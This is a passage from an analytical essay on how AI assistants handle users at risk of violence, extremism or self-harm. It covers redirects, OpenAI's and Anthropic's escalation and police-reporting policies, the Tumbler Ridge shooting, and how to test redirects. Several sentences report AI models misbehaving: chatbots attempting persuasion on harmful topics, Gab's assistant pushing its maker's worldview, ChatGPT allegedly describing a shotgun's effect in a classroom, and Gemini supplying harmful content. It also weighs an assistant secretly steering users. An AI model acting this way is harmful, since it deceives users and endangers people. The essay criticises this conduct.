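But hiding the assistant's aim seems to help less than one might expect. Participants in the original debunking study thought they were talking to a neutral AI system. When Costello and colleagues told people in advance that it would try to change their minds, the effect held up, as it did when the model only tried to inform. Only 132 people were in the group that knew, so the researchers could have missed a loss of a quarter of the effect, though probably not a much larger one. They also couldn't tell how many people an honest description would put off, since everyone had already agreed to take part. That is the main worry for an advertiser, because an advertisement that nobody clicks on achieves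 nothing, but it should matter less for an assistant, whose user has already started the conversation.

An advertisement is also a milder deception than secret steering by an assistant. The searcher can see that it is an advertisement, can usually tell the video's position within a minute or so, and can still compare it with the ordinary results. A user who was secretly steered might never find out, and would have no other results alongside the answer to check it against. A historian whom the assistant mistook for a sympathiser couldn't correct the mistake without knowing about it, though one sentence would be enough to do so.

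Discovery would do particular damage with this audience, because someone who believes that hidden powers manipulate public opinion would have found a real example. Rabb and colleagues worry that believers will see even an open debunking as part of the plot, and they suggest being transparent about the chatbot's goals and instructions. Blasiak's practitioners feared that covert use would feel like manipulation or surveillance, and that a person who learned too late that a "counsellor" was a chatbot might never seek help again. People who have nothing to do with extremism could also lose trust in the assistant, since they ask it about their health and taxes.

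A rule that permits secret persuasion in a good cause also depends on every company, and every government that pressures one, having a good cause in mind. Gab's chatbot shows that a company can build an assistant to promote its own worldview, and models from larger companies have argued for harmful ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that even the most cautious model tested in August 2025 attempted persuasion on unambiguously harmful topics in about a quarter of cases. The rate was later close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini got worse.

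The arguments against covert steering are stronger, but they don't require an assistant to begin every reply by stating its aims. If a user says that Jews control the media and the assistant replies that this is false and explains why, he can see what it is doing. It may also choose its words kindly, or ask about his job before it mentions the theory. It should not pretend to share his views, claim a past it never had, or deny that it is trying to change his mind when he asks. If it brings in a counsellor, it should likewise tell him what the service is for before he makes contact, even though some people will then decline.

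## When is a redirect not enough?

A redirect is not enough when someone seems close to hurting another person, because they can ignore a helpline number or a counter-message. Moonshot could do nothing more than redirect people, since it bought advertisements and never learned who saw them. The maker of an assistant can also refuse the request, have staff read the conversation, close the account, or alert a relative or the police. These responses do more harm than a redirect if the company is wrong about the user, and fear of them may discourage people from accepting help.

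### What a company can do besides redirect

OpenAI has described when it takes each step. The table summarises its statements from April and May 2026.

| Response | OpenAI's threshold | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer could meaningfully help someone commit violence | The user |
| Human review | An automated system flags the account or conversation | Trained staff |
| Ban | OpenAI decides that the user has committed a bannable offence | The user and staff |
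| Alert to parents | Possible signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account | The parents, who don't see the conversation |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern | One adult the user has chosen |
| Report to the police | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | The police |

The threshold for contacting the police leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI says a risk can be imminent and credible even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

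The trusted contact is the gentlest way to involve someone else, because the user arranges it in advance. An adult user nominates one person, who has a week to accept. If ChatGPT later detects a serious risk of self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the chat.

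This would be hard to extend to violence. Few people planning an attack would nominate someone to be told about it, and the obvious people to tell, such as relatives, may be in danger themselves.

Anthropic's published wording on the police is more permissive than OpenAI's. Anthropic may answer an emergency request from the police if it believes that someone could otherwise die or suffer serious injury. Its July 2026 privacy policy also lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. The policy allows Anthropic to report a user but doesn't commit it to do so.

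Some Claude models can also end a conversation, but only after several attempts at redirection have failed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, these models will not end a conversation if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exception partly addresses a concern of ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, about conversations ending while someone is in crisis.

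### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Fortune (2026) says the conversations showed a disturbing fascination with extreme violence. They included references to gun violence, and OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Logic. OpenAI did not identify credible and imminent planning, so it closed the account and took no further action.

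Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, was disappointed by what he heard, and the justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change, according to the law professor Geist (2026). Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Solomon promising that OpenAI would set up a direct line to the Canadian police, refer users to more local sources of help, and get better at catching banned users who return, as Van Rootselaar had done with a second account that its detection system missed.

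O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that the company would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. OpenAI seems to have begun these changes some months before the shooting, but evidently did not apply the new criteria to people it had already banned.

To judge the new rule, we would need to know how many accounts it would refer to the police besides the one known case, and how many of those belong to people who would never hurt anyone. The letter gives neither number, and it is easy to say in hindsight that a new rule would have caught one known case.

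A report might not have prevented the shooting either. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Nobody can know whether news that she was writing about guns would have led officers to act.

OpenAI also had many options between closing the account and calling the police. O'Leary's letter describes no attempt to direct Van Rootselaar to a counsellor or anyone else who might have helped. The ban briefly took away one tool, but it didn't address whatever was wrong or warn anybody.

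ChatGPT's replies may have been a more basic failure. According to The Canadian Press (2026), an article in September described alleged exchanges in which the chatbot vividly explained how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that account is accurate, ChatGPT should have refused to answer, regardless of what its maker decided about the police.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 how ChatGPT had interacted with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press. Several victims and families have sued, and the provincial government is considering its own legal options. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier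 called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Most automated flags for rare dangers are wrong, and human review is supposed to correct such mistakes. But review protects people only if somebody reads the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published in December 2026, describes a tiny group working through millions of ChatGPT messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing ones.

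A small team would struggle to review every flagged user. As a rough estimate, suppose OpenAI's systems flagged one in 10,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each. The 80,000 cases would take about 13,300 hours, or the full working week of more than 330 people. Reviewing each case within an hour would require more reviewers, because some would have to work at night and wait for cases to arrive.

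Delay also weakens an offer of help. A counsellor from ETA, the Ontario team in Moonshot's Canadian pilot, said that people are most motivated to change when they reach out: "If you wait a week, forget about it." A company should therefore show the redirect immediately and let the reviewers decide later whether to do more.

Anthropic bans so many accounts that it probably can't review each one carefully. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The company does not say how many of these bans were related to violence. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. A wrongly banned user can appeal and get the account back, but the police may have already contacted a wrongly reported user by the time the mistake is found.

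### Should companies have to tell the police?

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards against gun violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they want chatbots to withhold information such as how to build an untraceable gun or buy a gun without a background check. They also want humans to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. Finally, they want companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

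The prosecutors' most unusual request is for a "crisis protocol" that starts when a user shows both an interest in firearms and an intention to hurt themselves or others. The user could not then switch it off by calling the conversation a role-play, which would close an obvious loophole. The protocol would also occasionally affect a novelist, who would presumably have to start a new conversation or write the scene without help.

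Crisis teams are a useful addition to the usual options of a helpline or the police. They can go to a person who would never ring a helpline, and may be less likely than armed officers to frighten someone who has committed no crime. But a company can send a team only if it knows who the user is and where they are.

The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it chose that threshold itself and can change it. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told paNOW that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. She thought Canada could legislate, but called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

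Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, takes a more cautious approach. It would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in crisis situations and reduce the risk of harmful replies. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, services would also have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use it. These disclosures would supply some of the information missing from O'Leary's letter, although a count of reports would not show how many were justified.

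Companies already routinely report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known CSAM images. A match is strong evidence by itself, so the company doesn't have to guess what the user intends. A violent threat has no fingerprint to match, and the same sentence can come from a murderer, a novelist or a teenager in a bad mood. The success of CSAM reporting is therefore a poor argument for a similar duty to report violent conversations.

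### Would people still ask for help?

Someone who expects an assistant to call the police has a good reason not to confide in it. RAPS, the Quebec team in Moonshot's pilot, thought its clients opened up because they knew it was "not an equivalent of 911". This was only an impression, from a team that heard from seven people, but it matches what some ChatGPT users have said, including a woman who avoided the 988 line because she feared the police would come to her door.

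Moonshot describes RAPS as confidential and anonymous by design, but the partners agreed in advance on procedures for escalating dangerous cases. Counsellors commonly make the same exception to confidentiality. Most clients never come close to triggering it, and knowing about it does not stop them from talking.

An assistant could copy this arrangement, but its maker would be less able to judge when to break a confidence. A counsellor can ask a client whether he owns a gun, listen to how he answers and call him the next day. A reviewer at OpenAI reads a log of a conversation that has already ended, and the user may have been testing the chatbot or inventing a story. Diab argues that AI providers lack the context to tell when a threat is real.

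The case for reporting is strongest when a user has a specific plan. If he names a school and a date and says he has a rifle, the children's lives matter far more than his confidentiality. By then it also matters less whether the prospect of a report would have discouraged him from seeking counselling. The case is much weaker for someone who is furious, fascinated by past attacks and vague about the future, because many such people will never attack anyone and some might talk to a counsellor. OpenAI's looser criteria move the threshold for reporting closer to this second group. They would have covered Van Rootselaar, but they also give angry people who mean no harm more reason to keep quiet.

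A company can reduce the conflict by keeping offers of help separate from enforcement. Anthropic already says that using its crisis banner has no consequences for a user's account. Under a similar rule for violence, the company would decide whether to call the police based only on the conversation, not on whether the user contacted a counsellor, so accepting help would not make anyone more likely to be reported. For this to work, users would have to know about the rule and believe it, which will be harder if ThroughLine's planned extremism tool can itself alert the authorities.

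### Do bans and refusals drive people elsewhere?

Taylor warned that governments could make matters worse by pressing platforms to cut off users who have sensitive conversations. In support, Kaye reported that a New York University study had found that heavier moderation sent sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

*Digital Aftershocks* (2025), a study from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights by Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat and Luke Barnes, used publicly available material to follow far-right, far-left, violent Islamist and nihilistic communities from March to September 2025. Because it studied groups that recruit and spread propaganda across several platforms, rather than people talking to an AI system, it cannot show what a user does after an assistant refuses or bans them.

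Its findings are also less gloomy than the citation suggests. WRGA News reported that pressure from platforms and legal designation as terrorists pushed violent Islamist groups into smaller corners of the internet and limited their recruitment and propaganda. Displacement did some good, because a group that moves to an obscure channel loses most of its potential audience.

Someone using an assistant alone has no audience to lose by switching to another. He can ask the same question elsewhere within a minute, and another well-known chatbot may answer it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested the same request on four popular chatbots in May and June 2026. Claude refused every version and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, but Gemini supplied harmful content and ChatGPT fell in between.

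Users can escape oversight more completely by switching to a model with downloadable weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one at home, where no company can show a banner, review the conversation or report it. Users can also retrain such a model to refuse less. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch to one after a ban, so the claim that many do is a plausible guess.

Even if it is right, it counts against bans much more than against refusals. An assistant can refuse to explain how to make a bomb and keep talking to the person who asked. It would be absurd to give them the instructions just to keep them from leaving. A ban ends the contact, and the next chatbot they find could be one like Gab's Arya.

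A ban makes most sense for people who use an assistant mainly as a tool, such as the engineers in Yemen who wanted missile software, because it takes something valuable away from them. For a lonely or angry person, a company might do better to withhold anything dangerous, keep offering help and have somebody watch the account.

### Profiling people by their questions

Civil libertarians object to companies monitoring users' accounts. People ask assistants about illness, sex, religion and politics, often because they don't want to ask anyone they know. A company that uses such questions to judge whether someone is dangerous may mistake curiosity for a warning sign, and users can't correct that judgement if they are never told about it. Geist argues that making companies responsible for reporting private conversations to the police also creates risks.

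The objection applies even to a law that does not require reports. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will treat the duty to describe their procedures as encouragement to hand over private chats, which the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The prediction is reasonable, since a company that reported too little would face far more public anger than one that reported too much.

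Defenders of redirects can reply that a redirect does not have to identify anyone. Moonshot chose its audience by what people searched for or watched, never by age, race or gender, and it did not know their names. Ahmia showed its warnings without keeping records of individual users. An assistant could check a message for signs of danger, show a banner and discard the result. The user would be offered help, and there would be no profile for the police to request or a hacker to steal.

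This is a good defence of the banner, though anonymity can protect people less than it seems to. Moonshot's earlier Canadian campaign traced eight searches for one white supremacist tract to a single postal district. The defence also doesn't cover the stronger responses, because OpenAI must keep information about particular people to catch a banned user who returns or notice a threat that builds up over several conversations.

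Companies could limit the intrusion by setting a lower threshold for showing a banner than for keeping notes on the user. A banner can appear at slight signs of trouble if nothing about it goes on the user's record. The company would start keeping notes only when a conversation was alarming enough for a person to read, and would delete them if the reviewer found nothing wrong.

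## How could a redirect in an AI assistant be tested?

A company could test a redirect by randomly showing users one of two wordings and tracking what they ask the assistant over the next few weeks. The helpline could count the conversations that each wording produces. This would show which wording works better, but not whether either works better than no redirect. A company as large as OpenAI could collect enough data on suicide referrals within days. Extremism referrals would probably take much longer, because far fewer users are likely to qualify for them.

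### What the company can see

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to damage his former boss's car so that it crashes. The assistant refuses, offers to help him claim the wages he says he is owed, and links to a counselling service. If Moonshot had shown him an advertisement, it would have learned only whether he clicked and how long he watched. The assistant's maker can also see whether he rewords the question, starts on the wage claim or opens the counselling link, and what he asks if he comes back next week.

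Once the user leaves, the company doesn't know whether he spoke to a counsellor or hung up at the first question, took his request to another chatbot, or went to his boss's house. It may also lose track of him on its own service if he opens a second account.

Even the behaviour it can see is ambiguous. He may want both the wages and revenge, so accepting help with the claim doesn't prove he has given up on revenge. He may open the counselling link only to find out whether the company has reported him. Some people who rang Stop It Now after seeing Pornhub's warning had a similar worry.

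The number of repeat requests can fall for a bad reason, although it is the most tempting measure because these requests are common and easy to count. For example, a hypothetical company shows its old message to 1,000 people and a sterner one to another 1,000.

| What users did next | Old message | Sterner message |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 400 | 300 |
| Stayed and did not repeat it | 550 | 550 |
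| Stopped using the assistant | 50 | 150 |

The repeat rate falls from 40% to 30%, but no more people stayed and dropped the subject than before. An extra 100 left, perhaps for a chatbot that would answer them. A company that published only the first row would mislead readers into thinking the redirect had succeeded.

Disguised requests are harder to catch. If the company counts repeats with the same classifier that triggers the redirect, it will miss anyone who has learned to avoid the words that set it off. Trained reviewers could instead read a random sample of later conversations, without knowing which message each person had seen, and judge whether the person was still seeking the same thing. They should also check the assistant's first answer, because an assistant that gave away the instructions would get very few repeat requests.

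The follow-up also has to be long enough to include people who seek help late. Umbach and colleagues point out that people often put off seeking treatment. Someone might ring a helpline several days after seeing the number.

### Four designs

| Design | What it can establish | What threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Assign users to wordings at random | Which wording changes what people do on the service | Second accounts, and replies in which the model adds its own referral |
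| Change the wording each day | Which wording draws more taps, without tracking anyone | News, weekends, and effects that last into the next day |
| Launch in some countries before others | Whether a new redirect changes behaviour or helpline traffic | Events in one country, and too few countries to average them out |
| Collect anonymous totals from helplines | Whether people make contact | Other publicity, and incomplete records |

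Random assignment is the strongest of these because a news story or a new version of the model affects both groups alike. The company should randomize by account, so that each person always gets the same wording. Ahmia does not track its users, so on the days when it randomized messages, it had to pick one separately for each search. Someone who searched five times could have seen five different warnings, and any delayed effect of one would have affected the results for the others.

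Unlike Ahmia, an AI assistant may suggest a helpline in its own reply. Two banners may then seem equally effective because people are responding to the reply. The company therefore has to decide whether it is testing the banner, the reply or the combination, and keep everything else the same.

Changing the message daily is simpler, but it wastes a lot of data. For Ahmia's most effective warning, Ó Ciardha and colleagues estimated the odds of a click (clicks divided by showings without one) at 1.76 times those for the neutral message on days when messages were shown at random, with a margin of error from 1.66 to 1.86. The whole campaign had ten times as many showings, but the margin was much wider, from 1.34 to 1.90, because most of the comparison was between different days. The gap between the two margins is somewhat exaggerated, because the analysis of the random days treated every showing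 as independent, although one person can account for many.

Ahmia also rotated its messages in a fixed order, with the negative version of each theme always a day before the positive one. If the negative version still influenced people the next day, the results for the positive version would have included some of that effect. Randomizing the order would prevent this.

A staggered launch can show what happens when a redirect appears where there was none, which a comparison of wordings can't. Google's launch had two problems. The company agreed on its comparison countries only in April 2025, two months after the launch, and by then it had deleted most of the earlier records. It also made smaller changes to the notice in ten more countries, 12 days after the first group, but couldn't evaluate them because no suitable countries were left for comparison. An AI company could avoid both problems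 by choosing the order of countries at random and starting its counts several months before the launch.

Some users will still end up in the wrong group. A virtual private network (VPN) can make an American appear to be in Norway, so the company may show him one country's message and count him under another. Such errors tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. Umbach and colleagues recommend that other platforms run a randomised trial instead.

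None of these designs can show what happens after a user taps the notice unless the helpline takes part. For Google's study, the British, Australian and Irish services could count visits that came from the notice. The Canadian service could supply only its total traffic, and the American one had changed its web provider and had no reliable figures.

A company could arrange this in advance by giving each wording its own web link and telephone extension. The helpline would then report the number of conversations from each version, say 31 and 52, without sharing any information about the callers. It could also count how many conversations lasted more than five minutes, which would exclude people who only wanted to know if they were in trouble. The count would miss anyone who looked up the main number later, but the comparison would still be fair if that were equally common in both groups.

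### How many people a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real improvement. The usual formula for the number of showings needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates the company expects from the two messages. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five.

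Facebook's prompt and Moonshot's Canadian programme each produced about 5 conversations per 10,000 showings. For a test designed to detect a doubling to 10, *p*₁ is 0.0005 and *p*₂ is 0.001. The term in square brackets is then about 0.0015, the squared difference is 0.00000025, and *n* is about 47,000 per group, or 94,000 in total. Facebook's whole pilot had 57,523 showings. If Facebook had split them between two prompts, one twice as effective as the other, it would have had only about a 59% chance of detecting the difference.

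The number needed depends heavily on what the company measures.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Showings per group |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat requests | 40% to 37% | 4,100 |
| Taps on the link | 4% to 5% | 6,700 |
| Helpline conversations | 5 to 10 per 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Helpline conversations | 5 to 6 per 10,000 | 863,000 |

This gives companies a practical reason to measure taps instead of conversations, but a message can attract more taps without producing more conversations. For suicide, the biggest companies have enough users to measure conversations. If ChatGPT showed one message to each of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, it would have enough showings to detect a doubling in less than a day and a rise from 5 to 6 in about ten days.

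The formula assumes that every showing is independent. If each person saw the message three times and tended to respond the same way each time (a correlation of 0.5 between one person's responses), the company would need 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times as many showings, or 94,000 per group, from about 31,000 people.

Redirects for extremism might appear too rarely to test in a reasonable time. If one appeared 1,000 times a week, even the test for a doubling would take nearly two years. Several companies could share the work by testing the same two messages. ThroughLine supplies several of them and would be well placed to coordinate such a test if they adopted its extremism tool.

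### May a company withhold the redirect?

The most direct way to test whether a redirect works at all is to withhold it from a control group. Most people would rightly object to doing this when users mention suicide. A woman who says she wants to die could be denied a helpline number because she was assigned to the control group, and the company would be risking her life to learn how useful the number is.

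It may also break California's law on crisis referrals. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), kept the earlier draft's broad definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the same definition in a newer Californian law to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

Comparing two wordings avoids the problem because everyone gets a referral. But if both lead 6 people in 10,000 to a helpline, the company can't tell whether those people would have called anyway. Ahmia's neutral message was a sensible compromise, since it gave the researchers a baseline while still giving everyone a link to help. Some wordings would still be unacceptable. Ahmia's most effective warning reproached people for harming children, and a company should not try a similar tone on someone who is suicidal.

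The objection to a control group is weaker for violent extremism, because there is no standard referral to withhold and nobody knows whether ThroughLine's chatbot would calm people down or make them angrier. Counsellors may also be unable to see everyone who wants help. If a service can take 50 new people a month and 200 want to join, a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served, and it creates a comparison group. The other 150 would get the assistant's ordinary response, including its refusal to help with anything dangerous. The company would have to keep anyone who seemed close to violence out of the lottery and make sure a person dealt with them.

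Users in these tests can't give consent in the usual way, because it would be unreasonable to show a consent form to someone in a crisis. Outside approval therefore matters more. A regional ethics committee in Finland approved Ahmia's experiment, while Google relied on its own ethics, legal and privacy review for its use of search records. A company has an interest in approving its own experiments on people in distress, so it should not be the only judge of whether they are acceptable.

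Legislators could make testing easier or harder. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a bill that would make a companion chatbot stop replying if a user twice within 72 hours expressed an intention to harm themselves or others. The chatbot could reply again only after a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill's author hopes that the pause will send people towards trained professionals, but it might feel like abandonment to someone who has just confided in the chatbot. If every company had to introduce the pause for everyone on the same day, nobody could compare users who got it with similar users who didn't. Introducing it in random order over a few months would make that comparison possible.

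### Keeping the records safe

A good test depends on records that a company should be reluctant to keep, such as who talked about suicide or violence and what they asked next. The company can limit the risk by keeping only the results once the follow-up ends. It would record, under a random number, which message each person saw and whether they opened the link, repeated the request or kept using the assistant. It would then delete the study's copies of the conversations.

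Even totals can expose people when the numbers are small. If a service in a small country reported that one person had contacted it on Tuesday after a message about extremism, someone who knew of the call might guess who the person was. Monthly totals that leave out very small numbers would be safer.

### Who gets to see the results

Outsiders cannot check the best existing study, by Umbach and colleagues, because its data are not public. Google considers its data commercially sensitive, and the helplines withheld theirs for privacy reasons. Those are fair reasons not to publish raw records, but a company could still let independent researchers write the analysis, run it on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

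The researchers should also publish their plan before the test begins. Otherwise a company could check ten outcomes and report only the one that improved. If a redirect had no effect and the ten outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant.

American states have begun to require disclosure, but mainly of how often companies offer help. California's law limits annual reports to referral counts and protocols, so they can't include how many people followed the link. According to the California Legislature, an earlier draft also required regular independent audits and a count of the times the operator had detected suicidal thoughts. Comparing detections with referrals could have shown the public roughly how often a chatbot detected suicidal thoughts without offering a referral.

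Oregon and Washington will also make operators publish the number of referrals, under laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that Oregon also requires further help for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. An operator will have to detect these users to help them, so it could easily count them, but the law doesn't make it publish the count. Oregon's definition of a companion is narrower than the other two, and may leave out most general-purpose assistants.

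California came closer to outside scrutiny with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must submit to independent audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it.

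Earlier versions of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits and allowed child-safety researchers to see the audits in confidence. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, objected that the audits could expose sensitive business information and questioned researchers' access in particular. The final law does not require an annual report. According to CalMatters (2026), the attorney general can obtain an audit only for cause and must keep it confidential.

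These audits will check whether a company follows the law's rules, but a company could follow all of them without a single child contacting a helpline. A company can publish how often its own banner was shown and tapped, and how many conversations it led to, without a law requiring it, as Moonshot did for Facebook's prompt.
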